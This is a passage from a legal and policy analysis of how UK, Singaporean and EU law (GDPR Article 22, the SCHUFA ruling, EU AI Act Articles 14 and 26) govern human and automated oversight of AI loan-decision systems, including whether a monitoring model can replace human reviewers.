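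The FCA published the guidance on 19 October as *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good practices and areas for improvement. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in a summary published by LawFuel as *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), says it covers the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The firm advises clients to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and to be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* that the guidance also warns against relying too much on those providers. In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), a page of expectations for AI agents addressed to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

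Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the October guidance does little to clarify what the regulator expects, and describes a gap in senior managers' accountability for AI. Unclear guidance matters more under a test of reasonableness than under fixed rules, because examples of good practice, though not binding, influence what a regulator or tribunal would expect a competent manager to do. If the FCA clearly identified the use of an untested monitor as poor practice, a manager who used one would find it much harder to defend her steps as reasonable.

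### Singapore's proposed guidelines

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, also expects firms to identify the senior managers who run their core functions and hold them responsible for the staff and business under them. These expectations are set out in its Guidelines on Individual Accountability and Conduct, in effect since 2021. Departing from the guidelines is not in itself an offence, whereas a breach of the British duty of responsibility can lead directly to a penalty.

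In November 2025 MAS proposed separate guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* describes the draft as generally less prescriptive than the EU AI Act, but with detailed controls that are likely to require major compliance work. The proposal is therefore more specific than the SM&CR about how to manage an AI monitor.

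VietnamPlus' *Singapore proposed guidelines to manage AI risks in financial sector* reports that each firm would have to identify where it uses AI, keep an up-to-date inventory, and assess each use by its impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Boards and senior management would be responsible for the framework. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* lists controls that would apply over a system's life, including human oversight, testing, and controls on data, fairness and outside suppliers.

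According to Bird & Bird's *Singapore*, the proposal stems partly from concern about over-reliance on automated outputs without meaningful human oversight. The draft covers generative AI and agents, so a bank that used an AI model to monitor its lending model would have to inventory and assess both. A monitor that highlights missing figures for an officer would presumably score lower on reliance than one that releases decisions no one has read. The second monitor would then need stronger controls, but the bank would not necessarily have to return to human review of each decision.

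ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms in Asia, wants MAS to go further in this direction. In its consultation response, it argues that oversight should depend on context, use and impact, and that MAS should rely on its existing technology risk guidelines to avoid duplicate processes. Relying on those guidelines is reasonable for a spelling checker built into an email program, but less convincing for an automated monitor, because general technology controls may establish that the software is secure and available without showing how many bad decisions it lets through.

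The consultation closed on 31 January 2026, and MAS proposed to give firms 12 months to adapt after it issues the guidelines, according to Linklaters. Under that proposal, the transition would end no earlier than February 2027. In March 2026 MindForge, a project in which MAS works with banks and other financial firms, produced a toolkit to help firms manage AI risk. It can give managers practical methods and a common point of comparison, but firms do not have to use it.

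### Can a manager vouch for a monitor nobody has measured?

Supporters of personal accountability argue that it makes detailed rules on automated oversight unnecessary. A senior manager knows her firm's products and customers better than a regulator does and can change a test as soon as the technology changes. If her career and money are at risk, she has a reason to test the monitor properly.

This argument assumes that the manager can find out whether the monitor works and that she is better off knowing, but neither is certain. Suppose two banks buy the same monitor. At the first, the manager tests it, learns that it misses a fifth of wrong refusals, and keeps it because it still outperforms her officers. At the second, the manager accepts the vendor's brochure without testing the monitor. If both banks then wrongly refuse the same kind of applicant, the first manager's files show that she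 knew about the misses, while the second manager can say that nothing had alerted her to a problem.

A sensible regulator would treat the first manager better, and the TSB case suggests that the PRA would give the brochure little weight. But the legal standard is what one could reasonably expect of someone in the second manager's position, which depends partly on what comparable managers do. If few banks measure what their monitors miss, she can argue that she followed normal practice. Personal accountability is therefore least effective when a whole industry neglects the same test. Guidance can correct this by making the test part of what a competent manager should do.

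The regulators' actions also count against the stronger claim. The PRA added SS1/23 to a regime that already held named managers responsible, the FCA has published two sets of expectations on AI since October, and MAS is proposing AI controls on top of its accountability guidelines. All three seem to have concluded that managers need some description of good practice, even if not a detailed rulebook.

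FINRA could require US brokers to provide a signed estimate of what the monitor misses, and the same requirement would address most of the objection here. The estimate should come from people who neither built the monitor nor run the business it checks. The firm could make one senior manager responsible for it in her statement of responsibilities, which would also settle whether the task belongs to operations, lending or risk. If she had no estimate, the regulator could act before the monitor failed, without having to reconstruct afterwards what a reasonable manager would have asked.

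## Automated credit decisions under European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives rights to individual loan applicants, whereas financial regulators' rules on automated oversight are meant mainly to protect markets, customers in general and the soundness of firms. Article 22 of the GDPR limits when a bank may refuse a loan by software alone, and applicants refused this way can generally insist that a person review the case. A bank cannot meet either requirement by having a second program check the first.

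### What Article 22 restricts

Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* reproduces the text that gives a person "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision, such as an automatic loan refusal, has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Applicants do not have to claim their right under Article 22 for it to apply. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on how national courts interpret EU law, treats the article as a prohibition in principle. A bank that automates refusals without a legal ground is therefore in breach even if nobody complains.

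The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* summarises the three exceptions. A bank may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. A bank that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a specific law, that law must lay down the safeguards.

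So a bank can involve people at one of two points. If an officer genuinely takes part in a decision, Article 22 does not apply to it. If software decides alone, an officer must be available afterwards to applicants who object. The second arrangement is much cheaper. Say the bank refuses 15,000 of its 50,000 applications a day. At three minutes each, reviewing every refusal would take about 107 officers. If 2% of the refused applicants objected and each objection took half an hour, about 21 officers could handle them. (Automatic approvals need a legal ground too, though people seldom contest a loan they asked for.)

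The barristers' chambers Cloisters points out in *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that the word "solely" has long been a concern, because a firm might try to escape the restriction by having someone click a button. The EU's data protection regulators addressed this in guidelines finalised in 2018, which require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the software's output without any real influence on the result does not count as human involvement.

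The FSB's definition of meaningful oversight includes an incentive to intervene, but the guidelines do not mention one. An officer with full authority might therefore formally satisfy the guidelines even if their bonus depends on clearing 150 files a day.

### SCHUFA and the score that decides

SCHUFA is a German credit information agency. It uses personal data to calculate the probability that someone will repay a debt, and supplies this score to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to an applicant known in the court papers as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA to provide information about the scoring and delete some data. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but treated the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, since lenders chose whom to lend to. The data protection regulator in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went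 to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

Under SCHUFA's argument, applicants would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender that made the decision could not explain the score, and SCHUFA, which knew how the score was calculated, said it had decided nothing. Verfassungsblog (2023) identifies this gap in protection as one of the Court's two main arguments. The other was the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

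In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The credit agency must therefore comply with Article 22, as must the lender, as Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. According to the law firm Michalsons, the CJEU sent the case back to the Wiesbaden court to decide whether a German exemption permits this kind of scoring.

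The SCHUFA ruling weakens the position of banks that rely on a nominal human step. The Court looked at what determined the outcome, even though the company that formally made the final decision was not the one that produced the score. It did not rule on what a loan officer has to do. But it would be odd to treat a decision as solely automated when the officer almost always follows a SCHUFA score, but not when the officer almost always follows the bank's own model.

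The Court set no percentage, so it is less clear how much reliance is too much. An officer who agrees with the model 98% of the time may be accepting its results without reading the files, or may be reading them carefully and finding that the model is usually right. The bank would need other evidence that its officers use their judgment.

### When human involvement is only symbolic

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what evidence might show that humans were meaningfully involved in a decision. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said that a specialist team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court accepted this in 2021. The appeal court overturned that result because Uber had not shown that the team's involvement was more than symbolic. Uber had not properly explained the reviewers' qualifications and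 knowledge, and the reviewers had not had a personal conversation with the drivers. The court also ruled against the ride-hailing company Ola in a parallel case about drivers' access to information on automated decisions.

These rulings are not binding outside the Netherlands, but the Dutch court applied the same Article 22 that covers a bank in Vienna or Dublin. The rulings suggest that a firm has to prove that people were involved in its decisions, and that a log of approvals is weak proof. A bank would have stronger evidence if it recorded who its officers are, how it trained them, which documents they opened, and when and why they departed from the model.

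### Why a second model does not help

In the lending example, the lending model refuses an application, the monitor flags no problem, and the bank sends the refusal letter. The decision is still based solely on automated processing because both the model and the monitor are automated, and adding more monitors would not change that.

The CJEU has not ruled on whether an automated monitor can replace human review, but the SCHUFA judgment supports the inference that it cannot. The Court requires national law that authorises automated decisions to provide for sound statistical methods, technical measures that reduce errors and prevent discrimination, and at least the right to human intervention. A monitor is a technical measure that reduces errors, and the Court did not treat such measures as a substitute for human intervention.

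The bank also could not cite the people who designed the monitor as human involvement, a defence the ICO has already rejected in recruitment. If the monitor sends only doubtful refusals to an officer, the bank still needs an exception for every refusal that no officer sees.

The answer is less obvious if an officer reviews every refusal and the monitor only assists. A monitor that points out a missing income figure may help an officer with three minutes per file to make a real decision, which would take the case outside Article 22. But the reasoning in the SCHUFA judgment applies to monitors too. If officers confirm almost every refusal that the monitor has marked "no concern", that mark arguably determines the outcome. The refusals would then still be solely automated decisions, even though an officer reviewed each one. An outside company that supplied the marks might also owe applicants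 duties of its own, as the credit agency SCHUFA does, unless it only processed data on the bank's instructions.

The best argument against requiring human review is that the monitor may prevent far more mistakes. In the earlier example, it catches 400 of 500 wrong decisions. The table assumes that all 500 are refusals and that one in ten wrongly refused applicants objects. It shows how many wrong refusals the bank would correct, even if its officers got every objection right.

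| Safeguard | Corrected by the monitor | Corrected after an objection | Still wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human intervention only | 0 | 50 | 450 |
| Monitor only | 400 | 0 | 100 |
| Both | 400 | 10 | 90 |

On these figures, a bank that could have only one safeguard should choose the monitor, but the law does not make it choose. The ten people in the last row have no remedy inside the bank other than human review. The rule also has purposes beyond accuracy. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects it with human dignity and protecting people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. Someone who values that will want a person to hear the objection even if the refusal turns out to be right.

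### Contesting a refusal before a person

An applicant can't contest a refusal effectively without knowing the reason for it. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused to give a customer known as CK a €10-a-month contract. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that the operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria and refused the contract even though CK's credit score was good.

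In February 2025 the Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of how the decision was made, clear enough for her to understand and challenge it (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides (CDBF, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*).

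A bank that uses a monitor would presumably also have to explain the monitor's part, at least when it affected the outcome. If the lending model approved a loan and the monitor blocked it, an explanation of the lending model alone would be useless to the applicant.

Suppose a bank refuses a nurse a loan because its records attribute another person's unpaid debt to her. The monitor checks the refusal against the same records and finds it consistent. The bank's explanation mentions a default in 2024, so she replies that the debt is not hers and attaches proof. Under the regulators' guidelines, the officer who handles her objection must have the power to change the decision and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new she provides. He can check who owed the money and approve the loan. If he only ran the application through both models again, the result would be the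 same, and she would not have had meaningful human intervention.

Software could still help by gathering the records, translating the nurse's letter, or putting urgent objections first. It could also detect that 40 applicants have complained about the same data source, which an officer handling one file at a time would probably miss. But if a bank let an AI model decide the objections, people who had asked for a human decision would get a second automated one. The EU AI Act adds separate human oversight duties for most credit scoring of individuals.

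In practice, the right helps only applicants who use it. A refused applicant may try another lender instead of objecting, especially for a small loan. The bank also learns little from a low number of objections, because the refusals may have been fair or the explanations may have been impossible to follow.

### The EU's proposed rewrite

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The new text would allow decisions based solely on automated processing, but only under one of the same three conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that this turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. Because the conditions are the same, the rewording might matter mainly in doubtful cases, where a court must decide whether to read an exception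 narrowly.

The proposal's change to the contract exception would have a more direct effect. Regulators currently do not consider automation "necessary" if the firm has an effective and less intrusive alternative. They accept that a very large number of cases can make routine human involvement impractical, but a bank that employs loan officers is still open to the argument that those officers could have made the decision. Under the Commission's proposal, it would no longer matter whether a person could have made it.

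The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has resisted part of the Commission's proposal. An early compromise text appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22, and EDRi welcomed that change in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft, dated 22 June and included in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), again describes a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but its preamble keeps the Commission's point that a bank may automate a decision a person could have made. If several automated methods are equally effective, the bank should use the least intrusive one. The draft also preserves the right to human intervention "on the part of the controller", here the bank.

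None of this is law yet. The member states agreed their position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations can start once Parliament has agreed its own. Parliament expected to do so in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). In early December, however, the Swedish employers' federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, wrote in *Digital Omnibus* that Parliament's talks had paused because of disagreements within its largest group, the European People's Party. EU leaders had asked for a deal by the end of 2026, which no longer looks achievable.

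### What the United Kingdom has already changed

The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with Articles 22A to 22D. For most significant decisions, a British bank no longer needs to rely on one of the three exceptions. It may automate these decisions if it has an ordinary legal ground for using the data and applies the safeguards in Article 22C. Stricter conditions still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

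| | Current EU law | Commission's proposal | Council's June draft | UK law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Permitted on three conditions | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Permitted with safeguards, for most decisions |
| Does it matter that a person could have decided? | It may, under the contract exception | No | No | Generally not |
| Can a refused applicant obtain human intervention and contest the decision? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

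British banks must also tell applicants about such decisions and let them make representations. Using a second model does not exempt a bank from these duties, because British law also treats a decision as solely automated unless a human is meaningfully involved.

The government could change that test without another Act of Parliament, because Article 22D lets it make regulations that specify when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A future government might, for example, decide that it is enough for an officer to review a sample of the refusals that a monitor has cleared. Banks would welcome the savings, but applicants outside the sample would have no more human involvement in their cases than before.

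The argument for the British approach is that it fits how online lending already works. A bank that openly automates its refusals has no reason to pay officers to click through them, and could spend the money on monitoring and on having officers handle objections properly. The argument against it is that fewer people will see a refusal before it goes out, so more depends on applicants knowing their rights and having the time to use them. Regulators could test which effect is larger by asking banks how many refused applicants object, how many refusals officers reverse, and how often random checks of uncontested refusals find the same mistakes.

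## Human oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under the GDPR, a bank that automates loan refusals may need a person only when an applicant objects. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require a bank that starts using AI to score loan applicants to have trained staff who can monitor the system while it runs, overrule it and switch it off, whether or not an applicant objects. The bank may use software for much of the daily checking, but it must still assign oversight to people.

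### What the provider must build

The Act's main requirements apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include most systems that score individuals' creditworthiness. In its current text, available as the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act requires the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) to design the system so that it can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use.

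The aim of human oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which it operates. The provider can build measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For a lending model deployed by a bank, the provider might build a screen that shows the reasons for each refusal and instruct the bank to have staff check a sample of refusals every day.

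The provider must supply the system in a form that gives the overseers five abilities. The right-hand column applies them to the lending example.

| What overseers must be able to do | What it might mean at the bank |
| --- | --- |
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Know that the model is unreliable for self-employed applicants, and notice when refusals in one postcode double |
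| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that people tend to accept the model's refusals too easily |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a given score implies about the chance of repayment |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system | Approve a loan that the model refused |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Pause lending without losing the applications in the queue |

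The Act requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so people overseeing a model that grants €500 overdrafts may need less than people overseeing one that decides on mortgages.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The rule does not cover a bank that only checks whether a customer's face matches her passport.

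Recital 73, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that oversight measures should, where appropriate, include built-in limits that the system cannot override. These resemble the hard blocks in algorithmic trading. For example, a lending model might be unable to issue more than a set number of refusals an hour. Under the recital, these limits should accompany trained people with the authority to intervene, so it gives little support to a provider that wants to offer the limits in place of those people.

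### What the bank must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A bank must assign oversight to natural persons who have suitable competence, training and authority, and "the necessary support". The FSB's draft definition of meaningful oversight also includes competence and authority. Article 26 omits the FSB's third element, incentive, but its "support" arguably includes enough time to do the job, which the FSB's definition does not mention.

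The bank must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the bank has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Otherwise, the bank may organise its own staff and resources as it likes.

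A bank that develops its own lending model is both provider and deployer. A bank can also become a provider by adapting a general-purpose AI system to score borrowers. It would then have to make that system fit for human oversight, which could be hard without the original developer's help. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the AI Act, specifies that the developer must provide technical documentation, disclose known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give access for testing. These duties don't apply if the developer has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

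### Which financial systems are high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Two entries in point 5 directly concern finance, and both cover only decisions about natural persons.

| Use of AI | On the high-risk list? |
| --- | --- |
| Assessing an individual's creditworthiness or setting a credit score | Yes |
| Assessing a company's creditworthiness | No |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, by an express exception |
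| Assessing risk and setting prices for an individual's life or health insurance | Yes |
| Pricing car or home insurance | No |
| Trading shares | No |

The exception for fraud detection lets banks block suspicious payments quickly, but it could also remove some loan refusals from Article 14. Suppose a program flags an applicant's payslip as forged and the bank refuses the loan. If the program only detects fraud, the Act does not require a human overseer. The applicant still has as much interest in getting a mistake corrected as someone with a low credit score, and the GDPR may still entitle her to human intervention. A bank probably could not use the exception for a model that produced both a fraud warning and a credit score, because credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

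The monitor may itself be a high-risk AI system. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*). A monitor that only applies fixed rules, such as flagging every application without an income figure, may fall outside this definition, but one that uses machine learning to reassess each applicant would fall within it and would probably also count as evaluating creditworthiness.

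Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do not pose a significant risk. One exemption covers software that detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, provided it is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. This exemption seems to apply only where a person made the original assessment, so it may not cover a monitor at the bank, where a model made it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the exemptions are also unavailable to systems that profile people. A monitor that scores individual applicants profiles them, but one that only counts refusals by postcode probably does not.

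If the monitor is high-risk, it also needs human oversight. The same staff could oversee both systems, but they would have to understand the monitor's weaknesses as well as the lending model's. A bank could not meet the human oversight requirement by adding a third program to watch the monitor.

The European Commission published draft guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems on 19 May 2026, in three parts, with comments open until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's summary, having a human in the loop does not stop a system from being high-risk, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor the area in which the deployer uses it. A bank therefore cannot avoid Article 14 by having an officer sign every loan refusal. The Commission acknowledges in its *Draft Guidelines on the classification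 on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) that the guidelines are not binding and that only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) criticises this because no authority checks the assessment before the system reaches the market. A provider may describe its tool as mere support for a human decision even though people tend to follow its suggestions. The 2026 amendments simplified registration for exempted systems, but providers must still document their reasoning before release and show it to national authorities on request.

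### Where existing financial rules are enough

Banks and insurers already have to follow detailed rules on internal governance. To avoid duplication, the Act treats some of the duties it imposes as met when a financial institution complies with those rules.

| Duty under the AI Act | Do existing financial rules satisfy it? |
| --- | --- |
| Monitor the system's operation | Yes |
| Keep logs | The institution keeps them with its other regulatory records |
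| Run a quality management system, if it is the provider | Mostly, but not for risk management, monitoring after release or reporting serious incidents |
| Assign trained natural persons to oversee the system | No |

The last row is the most important one for automated oversight. The concession in Article 26 applies only to "the monitoring obligation" in paragraph 5, not to the duty in paragraph 2 to assign people. A bank whose governance rules allowed it to monitor a lending model entirely with software would still need human overseers under the Act.

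Paragraph 5 also requires suspending a risky system and reporting serious incidents. A bank's good internal governance may not also satisfy these duties, because neither is monitoring in the ordinary sense.

The concession saves banks from running two monitoring programmes for one model, but general governance rules may not require them to measure how many wrong refusals their monitors miss.

In November 2025, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which develops common rules for banks across the EU, published a comparison of the Act with banking and payments law, focusing on credit scoring. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, though it expected that banks would need some effort to combine the two sets of rules. Banking rules could still be consistent with Article 14 without requiring everything in it. The EBA planned to spend 2026 and 2027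 helping the authorities involved to cooperate.

The August 2025 opinion on AI governance from the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), the EBA's counterpart for insurance, covers uses that are not high-risk. It explains to national regulators how existing insurance law applies to those uses, and lists human oversight among the measures insurers should take in proportion to the risk. Setting car insurance prices with AI is not a high-risk use, so Article 14 does not apply, but the insurer's regulator may still ask who oversees the model. This supervisory expectation is much more flexible than the Act.

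National financial regulators will generally enforce the Act against banks and insurers. The 2026 amendments give the Commission's AI Office sole authority over many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, but exclude those that financial institutions provide in connection with their financial services. If a technology company sold a bank a credit-scoring system built on the company's own model, the AI Office would supervise the company and the national regulator would supervise the bank, so neither authority would automatically see both the company's and the bank's parts of the oversight arrangement.

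### Whether software can be the overseer

Article 14 gives some support to a bank that wants to automate most of its oversight. It does not require a person to approve each loan decision. It refers to interface tools and allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system. It also requires oversight to be effective, and a program that checks all 50,000 daily decisions may catch far more errors than a few officers could.

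The rule on biometric matches strengthens this reading. The legislators required two people to verify each match before anyone acts on it, but chose not to require human approval of individual outputs for credit. Article 14 therefore allows a human on the loop, at least when that is enough for the risks involved.

But Article 14 requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to natural persons, which excludes companies and programs. Article 14 also describes an overseer who understands the system's limits, resists the temptation to trust it and decides when to stop it. One could loosely say that an AI model does these things, but no one could sensibly give it the "training and authority" that Article 26 requires.

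The references to tools and built-in measures describe ways to make human oversight effective, so a tool that left no human overseer would defeat its purpose. The better reading is that AI may detect, rank and explain problems, and even block decisions until a person looks at them, as long as people keep real control of the system.

Users of a forum hosted by the Commission discussed a similar division of labour in June 2026, in response to Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026). Remy Wehrung expected firms to rely on AI agents to record the context of each decision and check that people had a chance to intervene. Mototsugu Shiraki replied that software can verify that a step took place, but cannot supply a person's reasons if nobody recorded them. These individual opinions have no legal weight and are largely compatible. At the bank, an agent could log what an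 officer saw and whether the refusal letter had already gone out, but it could not show that the officer had thought about the case.

Another contributor, Royce Priem, observed that some of this evidence exists only at the moment of decision. If the bank does not record whether an officer could still have stopped a letter, it may be unable to work that out six months later. A provider would have to design the system to record such evidence.

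### A lender that removes its overseers

Suppose the bank's monitor checks all 50,000 loan decisions a day and raises 400 alerts. Three trained officers, who work a combined 21 hours a day, investigate the alerts. At three minutes per alert, this takes 20 hours and leaves one hour for reviewing overall trends and unflagged decisions. The officers can reverse any decision and pause the model.

The bank then reduces its human review. The table shows how this would probably change its position under Articles 14 and 26, although no court has yet ruled on such an arrangement.

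| Arrangement | Does the bank comply? |
| --- | --- |
| Three trained officers investigate the alerts and can reverse decisions or pause the model | Probably |
| One officer handles all 400 alerts, at about a minute each | Doubtful, because the officer lacks time and support |
| Three officers read the alerts, but only the vendor can pause the model | Probably not, because they lack authority |
| The monitor acts on its own alerts; one trained manager watches live, can open any case and can stop either system | Arguable |
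| The monitor acts on its own alerts; the manager sees a monthly summary | Probably not |
| The monitor acts on its own alerts; the bank assigns nobody | No |

In the last row, the bank clearly breaches Article 26, and would do so even if the software caught every wrong refusal. Complying with financial governance rules can satisfy the bank's duty to monitor the system, but not its duty to assign people to oversee it. An outside provider might still have met its own duties by supplying a system that people could oversee, in which case only the bank would be in breach.

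The fourth row is the hardest case. The manager is a natural person with training and authority, and Article 14 lets the bank adjust oversight to the risk. However, she has to be able to notice when something goes wrong. If all her information comes from the monitor, she can spot only the faults it reports, and she would probably learn of the others from complaints. The arrangement would be easier to defend if she also received information the monitor had not selected, such as a daily random sample of decisions, results of seeded tests and the number of refusals that officers reversed after an objection. This might be enough for small overdrafts but probably not for mortgages.

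In practice, compliance would therefore end while people were still overseeing the system, once they could no longer find a fault without the monitor's help or could no longer do anything about one.

The bank could test in advance how much protection each arrangement gives. The Act does not apply to testing before a system goes into service, unless the test takes place in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The bank could therefore replay last year's applications freely, but an experiment on current applicants would need more care.

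Removing the monitor and keeping the three officers would also be a mistake. Working at the same speed, they could read about 420 of the 50,000 decisions. If 500 decisions were wrong and the officers chose files at random, they would find about four of the errors a day, which is too few for effective oversight. The Act does not require automated monitoring of a lending model, but a large lender may be unable to comply without it.

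Even the first arrangement does not satisfy the GDPR by itself, because officers see only the 400 flagged decisions and the other 49,600 are still solely automated. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision can remain automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if provider and deployer have met all their oversight duties under the Act, because under the CJEU's SCHUFA judgment, the test is what determined the outcome. They also doubt that SCHUFA's scoring counts as an AI system under the Act. If they are right, some traditional credit scores fall under the GDPR's restrictions but outside Article 14.

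### Whether it is enough to "remain aware" of bias

Adding people does little good if they accept whatever the system produces. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, complained that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea" (Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*). To address this problem, the Act requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. As far as Laux and Ruschemeier know, this is the first rule of EU law to explicitly mention a cognitive bias.

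They consider Article 14's wording on automation bias weak. A provider might think it has complied once it adds a warning to the manual, but knowing about a bias does not necessarily make people less prone to it. The duty also falls only on the provider, when the bank should bear it instead or as well. Bias depends partly on the screen the provider designs, but also on workload, tiredness, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The bank controls most of these, yet Article 26 does not mention automation bias.

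Enforcement would also be difficult. A regulator cannot observe awareness directly, and one wrongly confirmed refusal might be an ordinary mistake, so proof would usually require evidence from many decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the most practical evidence is expert testimony about working conditions, for instance from a psychologist who has examined the time stamps on decisions. If the bank's officers closed most of their 400 alerts within ten seconds, the expert could use those time stamps as evidence.

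Often nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow a recruitment example in which a provider's fairness target requires the selection rate for women to be at least 80% of the rate for men. A system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. This is evidence of unfairness, but with so few candidates the overseer might reasonably conclude that the process was fair. A regulator could not infer automation bias merely from her decision to accept the result. Lending has a similar problem, because the bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

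Because Article 14 elsewhere requires oversight to be effective, they read the weakly worded clause as requiring measures that actually reduce automation bias. They would apply the same standard to deployers, since people who succumb to the bias arguably lack the competence, training or support that Article 26 requires. On this reading, a provider could not rely on a warning in the manual, and a bank could not blame the provider while giving its officers a minute per case.

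This seems the most sensible reading, because otherwise the word "effectively" would add very little. But it is only an academic argument, and the text gives a provider's lawyers plenty of room to disagree. A stronger duty also calls for caution because, as Laux and Ruschemeier note, the science is unsettled and attempts to reduce automation bias can make people reject good outputs. An officer who learned to distrust the lending model might refuse people it had rightly approved. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore suggest that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases.

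### Spain's guide and the draft standard

AESIA, Spain's AI regulator, has published one of the more detailed official guides to applying Article 14. The guide is non-binding and grew out of a pilot in which companies tried out the Act's requirements. AESIA (2025) recommends more human involvement than the article requires. For high-risk systems, it says a person should usually validate each action, even when the volume is high. It does not particularly recommend having a human on the loop.

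The guide's closest example to lending is a system that proposes how much public aid a family should receive. An official examines each application and validates the amount. A lender that did the same for all 50,000 decisions a day would need about 357 reviewers, as calculated earlier. The guide accepts that people often cannot intervene in every action when there are so many, but it does not explain how a firm should reconcile that with the guide's recommendation.

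Part of the disagreement may be about definitions. AESIA describes a human on the loop as someone who reviews actions after they have taken full effect, and it worries that harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. A bank could address much of this concern by having an officer review doubtful refusals before they take effect. The guide's preference for having a human approve every action is also open to the usual objection that tired reviewers approve without reading.

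AESIA proposes a practical test for that problem. The provider would build in a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, and the deployer would check whether its staff notice. The bank might show each officer 20 refusals, each containing a planted mistake. If an officer corrected only 11, the bank would have much better evidence about automation bias than a signed statement that everyone had completed the training. AESIA would limit the mode to test environments, because planted errors in live work could cause real ones. However, staff who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

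A forced-error test complements a seeded test of the monitor because it shows what people miss after seeing the monitor's or the model's answer.

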